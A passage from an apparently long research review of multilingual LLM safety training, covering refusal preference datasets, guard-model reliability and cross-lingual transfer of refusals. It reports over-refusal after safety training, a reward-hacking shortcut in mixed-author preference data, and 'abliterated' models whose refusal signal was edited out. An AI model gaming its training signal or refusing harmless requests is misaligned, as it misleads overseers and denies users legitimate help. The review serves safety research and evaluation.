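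Fuller answers give the writer more chances to make a grammatical mistake, invent a law, or repeat harmful detail while explaining why it is harmful. The preference for them is also based more on judgement than on experiment. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues chose Mistral's longer answers by reading them rather than by comparing a model trained on long answers with one trained on short ones. MSafeTemp mixes answers of three lengths, which at least avoids tying refusal to one fixed sentence.

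### The target's own answers or another model's

DPO lowers the probability of rejected answers, which changes little in what users see if the target model was already very unlikely to give them. An unsafe answer that the target has just produced is a better example because it is a mistake the model really makes. This is the argument for how Egida and MSafeTemp obtain their rejected answers.

The two datasets differ in where the chosen answer comes from. In Egida it comes from another model, so the two answers in a pair differ in authorship as well as in safety, and the target may learn to recognise the author. *More is Less* (2025), which studies this problem in English safety data, reports that preference data from several models makes reward hacking more likely. In reward hacking, a model does well on the training objective through a shortcut, here by telling chosen from rejected answers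 without regard to safety. In one of the paper's experiments, the chosen answers came from an existing dataset and models generated the rejected ones, much as in Egida.

The researchers first matched the average length of the chosen and rejected answers, in case the model was learning to prefer one length. They also filtered the data to reduce differences in how relevant the answers were to the question. Neither change solved the problem, and the relevance filter left the ASR about the same. Whatever lets the model tell chosen answers from rejected ones is evidently harder to remove than a difference in length. Egida's pairs still made the targets safer in the team's own tests, so such a shortcut does not necessarily cancel the benefit.

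When both answers come from the target, as in MSafeTemp's second stage, they share an author and a style, and safety is the main difference left. But such pairs are hard to obtain. Suppose that each of the three answers to a harmful question is unsafe with probability $p$ and is otherwise a refusal. The chance of getting at least one of each is

$$
1 - p^3 - (1-p)^3 = 3p(1-p).
$$

If the model complies half the time, 75% of such questions give a pair. If it complies 3% of the time, only about 9% do, and if it complies 95% of the time, only about 14% do. The method therefore tends to miss the questions that the model almost always answers harmfully, along with those that no longer cause trouble. Egida's method does not have this gap, because an outside safe answer is available even when the target model never refuses.

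For Apertus-8B, Neuwinger and colleagues obtained 58,272 pairs, but only 5,088 came from harmful questions. Most harmful questions produced no pair because the model never complied with them after SFT. The team chose not to make up the shortfall with harmful answers from another model.

Fixed answers from other models are simpler to use. RefusEU supplies a complete pair for every question in every language, so a developer does not have to make the target model produce thousands of harmful answers first. The drawback is that some rejected answers are poor examples. The reviewer who read 100 questions per language also judged their answers and found that every chosen answer was a safe refusal, but the number of dangerous rejected answers ranged from 57 in German to 96 in Polish. In the German sample, only 72 of the 100 rejected answers responded to the question. When neither answer is dangerous,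 the pair can only teach the model to prefer a refusal to a vague or evasive reply, which may still be useful but is different from teaching it to avoid harm.

Neuwinger and colleagues also added the SFT loss on the chosen answer to the DPO loss, with a weight of 0.2. Plain DPO allows the safe answer's probability to fall. The added term works against this, which matters when both answers in a pair were plausible to begin with.

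### Whether to mix in harmless questions

Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues advise dataset makers to leave out safe requests. They tested this by mixing Egida's unsafe questions with Infinity-Preference, a collection of general preference data that made up 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the mix. The larger the share of general data, the higher the attack success rate (ASR), at every size of training set. A developer with only a few thousand pairs would therefore dilute the safety training by including pairs about something else.

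The experiment measured only ASR, so a model that declined everything would have scored best. The result therefore can't show whether the harmless questions helped the model keep answering harmless requests. The team's own tests point to a risk of over-refusal, since Llama-3.1-70B declined more than 20% of harmless requests after training on nearly 4,000 of Egida's pairs.

The choice of harmless data also matters. General preference data ranks one ordinary answer above another, so a model learns little from it about when to refuse. In a benign pair, the rejected answer is a refusal, so the model learns when refusing is wrong. Egida's experiment included no benign pairs.

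MSafeTemp depends heavily on this second kind of data. The team noticed that short one-sentence tasks in its safety data were almost always paired with refusals. A model trained on that data could learn to treat a brief "Write…" or "Explain…" as a sign of a harmful request. The team therefore had Gemma rewrite short harmful requests as harmless ones with the same structure, keeping sensitive words where they still sounded natural. The team translated some of these into the training languages and paired all of them with helpful answers.

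The results do not show the loss of safety that would be expected from Egida's advice. On the HarmBench portion of MSafeTemp, across 60 languages, the ASR of the instruction-tuned Apertus-8B fell from 10.3% to 3.0% after SFT. DPO lowered it further to 1.4%, although about nine in ten preference pairs concerned harmless questions, and over-refusal ended lower than it had started. Llama-3.1-8B's ASR fell from 15.9% to 1.7% after SFT, then rose slightly to 2.0% after DPO.

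In a comparison closer to what Egida tested, Neuwinger and colleagues trained two base models (pretrained but not instruction-tuned) on the safety data with and without the general instructions. Both versions of the training data included the benign questions. On harmful requests in attack styles, Apertus-8B had an ASR of 1.6% after SFT with the general data and 0.6% without it. Apertus-v1.5-8B had an ASR of 1.6% either way. After DPO, all four trained models had an ASR of 0.3% or below. General data may therefore weaken safety training slightly, but the effect appeared in only one of the two models.

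The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Egida's result is a good reason not to add unrelated preference pairs to a short round of DPO, but it doesn't justify leaving out benign pairs. The MSafeTemp results suggest that a model can train on very many benign pairs and still become safer. It is harder to tell how much of the improvement comes from those pairs, because the SFT data and the method of obtaining preference pairs also differ from Egida's.

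Benign labels are less reliable than harmful ones. Human raters agreed with 91% of the harmful labels they checked in MSafeTemp, but with only 65% of the benign ones. When they disagreed with a benign label, it was often because the softened request still seemed harmful to them. Where the raters are right, a helpful answer to such a request trains the model to comply when it should decline.

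## Checking synthetic data and the reliability of the checkers

Models generate most of the questions and answers in multilingual safety data, and other models filter them. A developer who doesn't read Latvian can't check thousands of Latvian refusals by hand, so the quality of the data depends heavily on these filters.

### The filters in order

RefusEU combines most of the usual filters with a manual review of what they let through. Krasnodębska and colleagues first compared three judges on the generated questions: Llama Guard 3, PolyGuard-Qwen and the general-purpose model GPT-4o-mini, which was given the same instructions as Llama Guard. The judges' labels matched more than 90% of the time. This is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems, because the generator was meant to make every question unsafe, and judges that flagged everything would have matched perfectly. Llama Guard and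 GPT-4o-mini agreed most often, but the team chose Llama Guard and PolyGuard for the filter because they disagreed more, which made agreement between them a stricter test.

| Item | Rule for keeping it | Finding of the manual review (1,200 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Both guards label it unsafe | 1,194 dangerous |
| Chosen answer | Both guards label it safe | 1,200 safe refusals |
| Rejected answer | At least one guard labels it unsafe | 974 dangerous |

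Keeping only texts that both guards flag as harmful lets in fewer harmless texts than keeping those that at least one flags, but it also loses more harmful ones. Suppose that each guard misses 20% of harmful texts and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, and that their errors are independent. If both must flag a text, the filter keeps 64% of the harmful texts and 0.25% of the harmless ones. If one flag is enough, it keeps 96% of the harmful texts and almost 10% of the harmless ones. Real guards tend to make some of the same mistakes, so a second guard helps less than this calculation suggests.

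The review fits that pattern. The rejected answers had to pass the loosest rule, and almost a fifth of them were not dangerous. The review found no failures among 1,200 refusals, so their true failure rate is probably below 0.25% overall. It covered only 100 refusals per language, however, which is enough to rule out only rates above about 3% in any one language. Refusals are also the easiest item to check, since a model wrote them on instruction and they usually open with an apology.

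The team checked the language of the data with fastText, a small classifier that identifies a language from words and short runs of letters. This removed questions and answers in the wrong language, but fastText can't tell whether a text is well written. One of the published Slovak refusals opens with "Omlouvám sa", which joins a Czech verb to a Slovak pronoun. A Slovak speaker would write "Ospravedlňujem sa". The mistake passed both guards and fastText, and the English machine translations that the reviewer read would also hide it.

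RefusEU needed no filter for translation quality because its questions were not translations. In MSafeTemp, a judge checks each translated template, and the pipeline keeps the best version after up to three rounds of repairs. Neuwinger and colleagues found early on that a judge would sometimes describe a question as harmful in its reasoning and then return the opposite verdict, which caused most of the early rejections. They now ask for a separate yes or no on each criterion and combine the answers in code. They also dropped a grammar check by a language model after a German audit showed that most of its complaints were false and that its corrections sometimes added errors.

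Some poor text is bound to remain without a grammar check. Native or fluent speakers gave 582 ratings for naturalness on a five-grade scale, and 31 of these were in the bottom two grades. The speakers mentioned literal translations and unfamiliar institutions. Greek and French had the lowest ratings, though with so few raters this may reflect individual taste.

The final judge in MSafeTemp rejected only about 1% of the harmful questions, but a rate that low could mean either a good generator or a lenient judge. RefusEU, by contrast, went from over 100,000 candidates per language to 4,289 pairs. If the full run used Mistral-Small-24B, the better generator in the pilot, filtering out harmless questions explains only part of that loss, because more than 60% of that model's pilot questions counted as unsafe in each of four languages. Matching across languages may explain much of the rest. Every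 training sample exists in all 12 languages, so a failure in one language may have removed its counterparts in the other 11. If each language passed 76% of its candidates independently, only $0.76^{12}$, or about 4%, would pass in all 12.

### Keeping test questions out of the training data

In a dataset like MSafeTemp, one seed can yield 15 harmful questions in one language. If a developer randomly put 80% of all questions into training, a test question from such a seed would almost certainly have at least one of the other 14 in the training data. The chance of having none is $0.2^{14}$, or less than one in a billion. A model could then score well on the test by remembering similar questions from training.

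Neuwinger and colleagues therefore assigned each seed to either training or testing, along with every translation, paraphrase and fill made from it. They also removed short benign requests that overlapped heavily with two of their test sets, and took everything derived from WildGuardMix out of the general instruction data. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues went further with Egida, whose training and test portions share no topics or attack styles.

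RefusEU assigned samples with the same style and category in different languages to the same portion, so that a Czech question in training would not have its Polish counterpart in the test. It also reserved 100 questions per language in each of the 14 harm categories for testing, which left few for training in the small categories. Only 135 pairs per language on suicide and self-harm passed the filters, leaving 35 for training.

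These precautions work only within one dataset. Egida contains 307 questions from HarmBench, and the test-only portion of MSafeTemp starts from 200 HarmBench requests. A developer who trained on all of Egida and tested on that portion would probably be reusing training questions in new languages.

### How often judges agree with people

In the Egida project, five of the authors read ten models' answers to 1,000 requests, and three of them labelled each answer as safe, unsafe or uncertain. With uncertain labels excluded, Llama Guard 3 agreed with the raters 77.67% of the time on average, while the raters agreed with one another 75.48% of the time. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues conclude that Llama Guard 3 is reliable.

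The comparison may make the guard look better than it is. The human figure of 75.48% is described as the agreement rate between the three raters of each answer, which could mean the share of answers on which all three agreed. If so, any two raters would agree more often than that on average, because with two possible labels, one of the three pairs still matches when the vote is split. Their agreement rate would be 75.48% plus a third of the remaining 24.52%, or about 84%, which is higher than the guard's. Leaving out uncertain cases also removes many of the hardest answers. The requests were in English, so the study doesn't show how the guard would do in Latvian.

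GPT-4 fared less well as a judge when checked against native speakers. In *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) trained versions of Aya 23 8B, a multilingual model from Cohere, and used GPT-4 to judge the models' answers. They then paid native speakers of English, French, Spanish, Hindi, Russian and Arabic to judge a sample of answers to held-out prompts.

The last column of the table is an estimate from the published figures. If $H$ is the share that people called harmful, $G$ the share that GPT-4 called harmful and $A$ their rate of agreement, then the share of all answers that people called harmful and GPT-4 called safe is

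$$
m = \frac{(1-A) + (H-G)}{2}.
$$

Dividing $m$ by $H$ gives the proportion of harmful answers that GPT-4 missed. The result is approximate because the GPT-4 figures are averages over ten random samples.

| Model | Harmful, GPT-4 (%) | Harmful, native speakers (%) | Agreement (%) | Harmful answers missed by GPT-4 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30.8 | 56.7 | 66.8 | 52 |
| DPO only | 22.3 | 38.3 | 75.3 | 53 |
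| SFT, then DPO | 14.4 | 30.5 | 79.7 | 60 |
| SFT only | 11.2 | 25.6 | 81.8 | 64 |

GPT-4 missed more than half of the answers that native speakers considered harmful. Aakanksha and colleagues describe the agreement as high, but it rises down the table mainly because safe answers become more common, and two judges who both label nearly everything safe will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is 0 when two judges agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. The same figures give a kappa of about 0.37 for the base model and 0.41 after SFT, so agreement beyond chance improves only slightly.

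GPT-4 ranked the four models in the same order as the native speakers did. Its judgments are therefore better evidence of which model is safer than of how much harm remains.

In MSafeTemp, people checked the labels on questions, not answers. They endorsed 91% of harmful labels and 65% of benign ones, but part of that gap comes from uncertain or skipped judgements. Of 300 judgements on benign labels, raters called the label wrong in 57, answered "unsure" in 37 and skipped 10. Counting only definite verdicts, they accepted 77% of benign labels and 96% of harmful ones. The form showed the assigned label and asked whether it was correct, which may have nudged raters towards accepting it. A blind study would probably find lower agreement.

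Neuwinger and colleagues also compared their main judge, GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, with two Llama judges on answers from six versions of two models. Only one of the Llama judges, Llama-3.3-70B, also judged whether answers to harmless questions were refusals, and it agreed closely with the main judge on this task (kappa 0.90). Both Llama judges agreed with the main judge much less about harm, especially outside English.

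| Second judge | English (kappa) | High-resource (kappa) | Medium-resource (kappa) | Low-resource (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.42 |

Most of the disagreement arose because the main judge was stricter. It flagged 1,134 of the answers that it and Llama-3.3-70B both scored, and Llama-3.3-70B rated 611 of those as safe. The main judge also counts partial help as harmful, along with information that has both harmful and legitimate uses. The choice of judge therefore partly determines what counts as harmful, and it can change results considerably. For Llama-3.1-8B on the HarmBench questions, the gap in attack success rate (ASR) between translated and English requests was 5.7 percentage points with the main judge and 10.5 with Llama-3.3-70B. For Apertus-8B, the gap reversed with Llama Guard 4, though that estimate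 was very noisy.

### Guard models outside English

Llama Guard 3 officially supports eight languages, so it does not officially support at least four of RefusEU's 12. PolyGuard covers 17, and its training data has about 1.9 million examples, including human-checked translations of WildGuardMix. CultureGuard, also from 2025, adapts its training data to different cultures.

In *CREST*, Bansal and Mishra (2025) compared several guards across languages. They work for Repello AI, which sells AI security, and CREST is their own guard, a small classifier trained in 13 languages and designed to work in 100. They chose the 13 by grouping languages that an existing multilingual model represents similarly and taking one or two from each group.

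Their measure is the F1 score, which combines precision $P$ (the share of flagged texts that are really unsafe) and recall $R$ (the share of unsafe texts that the guard flags):

$$
F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.
$$

The language columns below are averages over six safety tests, machine-translated for every language except English. The last column is for Cultural Kaleidoscope, a set of examples whose safety labels reflect regional norms.

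| Guard | English (F1, %) | French (F1, %) | German (F1, %) | Italian (F1, %) | Cultural Kaleidoscope (F1, %) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 85.8 | 84.1 | 82.8 | 84.0 | 26.9 |
| PolyGuard, small version | 87.3 | 86.6 | 84.7 | 86.0 | 55.3 |
| DuoGuard | 73.2 | 73.8 | 76.9 | 61.4 | 76.6 |
| CREST-Large | 86.4 | 86.1 | 85.7 | 86.1 | 56.8 |

Llama Guard and PolyGuard lose only one to three points in these European languages. DuoGuard, which supports 29 languages, has much less consistent scores. However, the tests are fairly easy for all three. Some, including HarmBench, contain only harmful requests, so a guard that flagged everything would get a perfect score. Machine translation also tends to produce standard wording, without the slang and spelling mistakes of real users.

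There is less evidence for smaller languages. CREST-Large averages between 82.6% and 86.3% in 11 low-resource languages, including Slovenian, Hausa and Javanese, compared with 86.3% in English. Bansal and Mishra did not test the other guards in these languages because most of them don't support them. CREST's results show that a guard can perform well on translated text in a language it was not trained on, but they provide little evidence about how Llama Guard handles Latvian.

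The guards' scores differ far more on the cultural test than they do across languages. PolyGuard-Qwen, the larger version that RefusEU uses, scores 75.7%, while Llama Guard scores 26.9%. If Llama Guard's low score comes mainly from missed harms, a filter that keeps only the questions both guards flag will discard most of the local harms that PolyGuard recognises.

### When the same models select and score

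RefusEU uses Llama Guard and PolyGuard to filter both the training data and the test questions, and to score the trained models. If both guards miss some kind of harm, questions about it never enter the training data or the test, and harmful answers of that kind count as safe. GPT-4o-mini can't correct this because it judges only the cases where the two guards disagree.

A hypothetical example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose the guards recognise 80% of the harmful requests in a language. After training, the model complies with 2% of those requests, but still complies with half of the ones the guards miss. The true rate of harmful answers is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 50% = 11.6%. The filtered test contains only requests that the guards recognise, so the measured rate is 2%.

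Egida and the Aya study have a similar circularity problem. Llama Guard 3 labelled Egida's safe answers and also scored the models trained on them. In the Aya study, GPT-4 picked the preferred answer in each training pair and later judged the trained models. The Aya study also has human verdicts, which give some indication of how circularity might affect the results. SFT cut harmful answers by 64% according to GPT-4, but by 55% according to native speakers. The share of harmful answers that GPT-4 missed also rose, from about 52% to 64%. We would expect this if the model had learned to avoid the harms GPT-4 detects more than the ones it misses. But the samples are small, and the harmful answers that remain after training may simply be harder for any judge to recognise.

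MSafeTemp reduces the problem but does not remove it. It uses GPT-OSS-120B to check the training data and GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B to score the results, which are separate models from the same family. The comparison with the Llama judges is a partial safeguard. PolyGuard would be a poor choice for a further check because it was trained on translations of WildGuardMix, the source of MSafeTemp's training questions.

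An independent check would start with questions that the selecting guards had not filtered. Native speakers would then label the trained model's answers without seeing any judge's verdict. They would need to read answers that the judge had passed as well as those it had flagged, because only the passed ones reveal what it misses. The true rate of harmful answers is then

$$
h = q\,p_1 + (1-q)\,p_0,
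$$

where $q$ is the share of answers that the judge flags, $p_1$ the share of flagged answers that people find harmful, and $p_0$ the share of passed answers that people find harmful. For the Aya base model, $q$ is 30.8%, $p_1$ about 88% and $p_0$ about 43%, which gives back the native speakers' 56.7%. More than half of that total comes from answers that GPT-4 had passed.

For a model that seems very safe, $p_0$ matters most. If speakers read 300 passed answers and find none harmful, $p_0$ is probably below 1%. Doing this in all 12 RefusEU languages would take 3,600 readings. The work is slow and unpleasant, but there is far less of it than in reading the training data.

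Neuwinger and colleagues partly checked RefusEU by using the MultiJail questions and their own judge to test a public model trained on it. The model gave almost no harmful answers, so the benefit of RefusEU does not seem to depend on its own guards. But RefusEU includes only two of MultiJail's ten languages, English and Italian, so the test did not cover its Slavic and Baltic languages, where there is the least evidence that its guards work.

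## How far safety training in one language reaches others

Krasnodębska and colleagues ran the most detailed test of cross-lingual transfer, training two Llama models on different selections of languages from RefusEU. Training on English alone removed most of the harmful answers in all 12 languages, but the larger model still had many failures in Slovenian and Slovak. The smaller model's figures look better, but it often stopped answering in the user's language.

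### Four training mixtures

The team wanted to see what its own training added, so it started with models that hardly refuse. It used versions of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B (8 and 70 billion weights) that other developers had "abliterated", or edited to remove the internal signal that normally leads to a refusal. On average over the 12 languages, the edited 8B model gave harmful answers to 59% of the test questions and the edited 70B model to 68%.

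The edit worked unevenly across languages. The 8B model's ASR was 74.7% in English and 79.0% in Polish, but only 26.2% in German, so a low German ASR after training partly reflects its low starting point. Traces of Meta's original safety training may also survive in every language, and new training could revive them. A model that had never learned to refuse might show less transfer between languages.

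Krasnodębska and colleagues trained each model with direct preference optimization (DPO) on four mixtures. Each mixture has 2,889 preference pairs for every language it includes, and they trained for three passes over the data. The test has 1,400 questions per language. They count English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese as high-resource, and Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian as low-resource.

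| Training data | Pairs | 8B, high-resource (ASR, %) | 8B, low-resource (ASR, %) | 8B, all (ASR, %) | 70B, high-resource (ASR, %) | 70B, low-resource (ASR, %) | 70B, all (ASR, %) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 59.77 | 58.99 | 59.38 | 67.17 | 68.69 | 67.93 |
| English only | 2,889 | 1.76 | 3.29 | 2.52 | 1.17 | 9.06 | 5.12 |
| Six high-resource languages | 17,334 | 2.56 | 3.85 | 3.20 | 0.59 | 5.18 | 2.89 |
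| All except English | 31,779 | 1.36 | 2.89 | 2.13 | 1.17 | 2.86 | 2.01 |
| All 12 (balanced) | 34,668 | 1.06 | 5.98 | 3.52 | 0.17 | 0.77 | 0.47 |

For the 70B model, English-only training cut the average attack success rate (ASR) from 67.93% to 5.12%, so most of the effect carried over. The remaining failures were concentrated in a few languages. ASR was 0.05% in English, but 19.80% in Slovenian, 13.54% in Slovak and 8.21% in Lithuanian. Balanced training brought every language below 1.5%. Meta's ordinary instruction-tuned 70B model averages 3.01% on the same test, between the English-only and balanced models.

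The order reverses for the 8B model, with an average ASR of 2.52% after English-only training and 3.52% after balanced training. Krasnodębska and colleagues write that balanced training had the lowest ASR for both models, but in their table the balanced mixture has the highest ASR of the four for the 8B model, and the mixture without English has the lowest. Their conclusion that English-only training does not ensure safety in other languages therefore rests mainly on the 70B results.

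The differences between the 8B mixtures are also small, and the paper gives only one result for each mixture, so the order might change in repeated runs. Results for single languages may vary a lot. When the team left English out of the balanced mixture, the 70B model's ASR in Polish rose from 0.55% to 8.25%, even though all the Polish pairs remained. English-only training had given 2.12% in Polish, so neither language's data explains the jump.

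### More data, and answers in the wrong language

The balanced set has 12 times as many pairs as the English one, so the model trains for 12 times as long. Some of the balanced set's advantage in the 70B model could come from quantity rather than language. A fairer comparison would cut the balanced set to 2,889 pairs, about 240 per language, but none of the runs used such a set.

The other 70B runs help separate the effect of more data overall from the effect of data in the language itself. Going from six languages to 12 doubles the data. In the high-resource languages, which are in both mixtures, ASR fell from 0.59% to 0.17%, or to less than a third. In the low-resource languages, which had no pairs in the smaller mixture, it fell from 5.18% to 0.77%, or to about a seventh. Data in a language therefore seems to help beyond adding to the total. The English-only run was long enough to teach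 refusal in English, where almost no harmful answers remained. Its failures in Slovenian are therefore failures of transfer, though a longer run might have reduced them.

Language consistency, the share of answers given in the language of the question, makes the 8B results harder to interpret. It is close to 100% for the 70B model after nearly every kind of training. For the 8B model, it was about 91% after the edit that removed the model's refusals, and training lowered it further. After English-only training, it fell from 88.1% to 44.6% in German, from 82.1% to 40.8% in Czech, from 73.8% to 23.4% in Slovak and from 87.1% to 43.7% in Slovenian. These are drops of 41 to 50 percentage points, although the paper's text describes them as nearly 40%.

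A refusal in English still counts as safe when the question was in Slovak, so ASR alone hides the problem. A stricter measure would be the share $s$ of answers that are both safe and in the right language. The paper does not report it, but the published figures limit its possible values. If $c$ is the language consistency and $a$ is the ASR, then

$$
c - a \;\le\; s \;\le\; \min(c,\, 1-a).
$$

The lower limit applies if every harmful answer is in the right language, and the upper limit applies if harmful answers and answers in the wrong language overlap as much as possible. The last column below shows the average of the limits calculated for each language. All the averages are calculated from the paper's figures for single languages, because a few of its printed averages do not match those figures.

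| Training data for the 8B model | High-resource (consistency, %) | Low-resource (consistency, %) | All (consistency, %) | Safe and in the right language (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97 | 84 | 91 | 32–41 |
| English only | 87 | 49 | 68 | 66–68 |
| Six high-resource languages | 92 | 69 | 81 | 78–80 |
| All except English | 76 | 64 | 70 | 68–70 |
| All 12 (balanced) | 67 | 70 | 69 | 65–68 |

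On this measure, English-only and balanced training are about equal overall, and the mixture of six high-resource languages does clearly better than both. English-only training does better than balanced training in the high-resource languages but worse in the low-resource ones. There, at most 49% of answers are safe and in the right language after English-only training, compared with at least 64% after balanced training. The ranking of the 70B mixtures stays the same, with balanced training first.

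The wrong-language answers probably also contribute to the reversed order, because a model that answers in another language may simply be refusing with a standard phrase. In nine of the 11 non-English languages, whichever 8B model (English-only or balanced) answered more often in the language of the question also had the higher ASR. The clearest case is French, where the balanced model answered only 22.3% of questions in French and had an ASR of 1.29%, while the English-only model answered 95.1% in French and had an ASR of 4.29%.

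Balanced training damaged French even though a twelfth of its pairs were in French. One likely reason is that the chosen and rejected answers to a French question are both in French, so DPO never directly trains the model to prefer a French refusal to an English one. A developer could add pairs in which the rejected answer is a refusal in the wrong language, but Krasnodębska and colleagues did not test this.

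Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Bridges Safety?*, made a similar comparison using a method that changes less than 1% of a model's weights. For Gemma-2-9B, safety data in English alone lowered the average ASR on MultiJail across English, Chinese, Korean, Bengali and Swahili from 12.32% to 3.87%. Data in English and other languages lowered it to 2.29%, so English alone produced more than four fifths of the improvement. For Qwen3-8B, English data seemed to raise ASR from 15.17% to 23.39%, while the combined data lowered it to 8.29%. However, the paper elsewhere gives Qwen3-8B a starting average of 43.87% on MultiJail. The choice of languages probably can't explain this difference, so the Qwen3-8B results are hard to interpret.

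### One training language at a time

Krasnodębska and colleagues also trained the 8B model on each of the other 11 languages separately. Each run used 2,889 pairs, as the English-only run did, so the amount of data no longer differs. The full results form a 12-by-12 grid of training and test languages. The table condenses this grid, listing first the training languages whose effect spread furthest.

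| Training language | Tested in the same language (ASR, %) | Tested in English (ASR, %) | Average of the 11 other languages (ASR, %) | Average of the 11 other languages (consistency, %) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 65 |
| French | 1.1 | 1.1 | 3.7 | 45 |
| German | 1.2 | 3.9 | 6.2 | 46 |
| Polish | 3.4 | 12.0 | 8.6 | 60 |
| Czech | 1.2 | 10.5 | 8.9 | 60 |
| Spanish | 0.8 | 6.6 | 8.9 | 60 |
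| Italian | 4.7 | 3.7 | 11.4 | 88 |
| Slovenian | 1.6 | 18.2 | 11.6 | 62 |
| Slovak | 5.0 | 17.6 | 11.7 | 66 |
| Portuguese | 4.9 | 5.3 | 12.1 | 83 |
| Lithuanian | 5.0 | 26.6 | 16.0 | 42 |
| Latvian | 8.1 | 35.0 | 22.0 | 60 |

Safety training in English carries over best to other languages. After it, the attack success rate (ASR) averages 2.7% in the other languages and is highest in Latvian, at 6.16%. After training in Latvian, the ASR is 35% in English, 33% in Polish and 26% in Spanish. That is still a large improvement, since the edited model's ASR in English was nearly 75% before training, but a developer could not rely on it.

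Language consistency also affects the results in this table. The model trained on French has the second-lowest ASR in other languages, but it answered only 3.4% of Slovenian questions in Slovenian. The models trained on Italian or Portuguese kept to the user's language much better but gave more harmful answers. Lithuanian is an exception, since training on it produced both low consistency and high ASR.

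The results for English questions avoid this problem, because each of these models answered at least 99.8% of them in English. Safety training transfers to English much more weakly from languages with less text online. Training on French, Italian, German, Portuguese or Spanish leaves an ASR between 1% and 7% in English. Training on one of the four Slavic languages leaves between 10% and 19%, and training on Lithuanian and Latvian leaves 27% and 35% respectively.

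Poor Latvian data is unlikely to be the main reason the French pairs had a far wider effect than the Latvian pairs. In the manual review of RefusEU, 63 of the 100 rejected answers were dangerous in both French and Latvian.

In seven of the 11 cases, English training protected a language better than training in that language did. In Latvian, for example, ASR was 6.16% after English training and 8.07% after Latvian training. Five of the seven languages (Spanish, Portuguese, Polish, Lithuanian and Latvian) had nearly the same consistency after both kinds of training, so a switch to another language doesn't explain the difference there. For this small model and these plain refusals, 2,889 English pairs seem to protect Latvian at least as well as 2,889 Latvian ones. No one has run the same set of comparisons for the 70B model, in which English training worked much less well for the low-resource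 languages.

Safety training tends to carry over well between related languages. After training on Spanish, the lowest ASR in any other language is in Portuguese (1.93%), and after training on Portuguese, it is in Spanish (2.07%). Czech training works best in Polish (3.88%) and Slovak training in Czech (4.61%). But the choice of training language matters more than kinship. The ASR in Polish is lower after training on English, French or German than after training on Czech. After training on Italian, the ASR is higher in Spanish (12.36%), a close relative, than in German (7.94%). Lithuanian and Latvian are also related, but training on either one helps little in the other, with ASRs of 13.79% and 18.04%.

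### Languages absent from the training data

Developers who train on many languages still can't cover every language, so they also need to know what happens in those they leave out. Neuwinger and colleagues trained on MSafeTemp's safety data in English and 43 other languages, then tested on 59 languages besides English, 16 of which were not in the safety training data. The test used the HarmBench portion, so the harmful requests also differed from those in training.

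| Model | 43 trained languages, before and after (ASR, %) | 16 unseen languages, before and after (ASR, %) |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 10.2 → 1.1 | 11.0 → 2.3 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 24.3 → 2.8 | 15.1 → 3.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0 → 2.0 | 16.0 → 2.1 |

These figures are for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) followed by DPO. For every model, results in the unseen languages ended within 1.2 points of those in the trained languages, and Llama showed almost no difference. All three models had already had general safety training, so the experiment measures how far an improvement spreads, not whether a model can learn to refuse without that earlier training.

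Many of the unseen languages have a close relative in the training data. Bosnian is close to Croatian and Serbian, for example, and Galician to Portuguese. These similarities cannot fully explain the results, because Apertus also did well in languages without such a relative, with an ASR of 1.7% in Basque and 1.3% in both Georgian and Welsh.

After training, Apertus was still much weaker in two of the unseen languages, with an ASR of 9.7% in Zulu, down from 12.4%, and 6.9% in Hausa, down from 11.1%. Without those two, its average in the unseen languages would be 1.4%, close to its 1.1% in the trained ones. Its ASR in Zulu stayed high even though the training data included Swahili, a related language. In the African languages it was trained on, its ASR fell much further, from 31.8% to 1.3% in Amharic, from 26.7% to 1.2% in Yoruba and from 13.9% to 1.4% in Swahili. Llama's ASR after training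 was also highest in Zulu, at 6.4%, though it had fallen from 26.9%. For languages like Zulu and Hausa, safety data in the language itself may still be worth building.

A model can become less safe in a language even when the safety training data includes it. Amharic was in the training data, but Olmo's attack success rate in Amharic rose from 5.8% to 23.1%. The original model may have written Amharic too poorly to give harmful answers, and training may have made it more fluent, but the published figures aren't enough to confirm this.

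The MultiJail test of the public RefusEU model also suggests that safety training carries over to other languages, since Italian is the only non-English language the two datasets share. Neuwinger and colleagues measured an average ASR of 0.0% across MultiJail's nine non-English languages, compared with 3.3% for the ordinary Llama-3.1-8B that the model was trained from. This is strong transfer by ASR, the usual measure, but ASR does not show whether someone who asked in Bengali received a refusal in Bengali. In RefusEU's own experiments, the 8B models often did not give their refusals in the language of the request.

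### Earlier results on refusals and toxic text

Research from 2024 was much less encouraging about refusals. In *The Language Barrier*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B on safety data from HH-RLHF, a public English collection of conversations and preferences. They machine-translated the data and pooled it across ten languages, five high-resource (English, Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese and French) and five low-resource (Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Halh Mongolian and Urdu).

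They compared SFT with the older method that DPO simplifies, which uses a separate reward model and reinforcement learning. They sorted answers into harmful, harmless and irrelevant. Their harmful rate leaves out the irrelevant ones, so it is not the same as ASR:

$$
\text{harmful rate} = \frac{\text{harmful}}{\text{harmful} + \text{harmless}}.
$$

| Model | High-resource (harmful rate, %) | Low-resource (harmful rate, %) |
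|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B before safety training | 77.4 | 80.4 |
| After multilingual SFT | 57.4 | 70.6 |
| After multilingual SFT and reward-based training | 66.0 | 78.0 |
| Meta's own chat version | 35.6 | 57.0 |

SFT lowered the harmful rate by 20.0 points in the high-resource languages and 9.8 in the low-resource ones. The paper reports 23.0 for the high-resource group, apparently calculated from the low-resource starting rate of 80.4%. Its other two high-resource reductions contain the same error.

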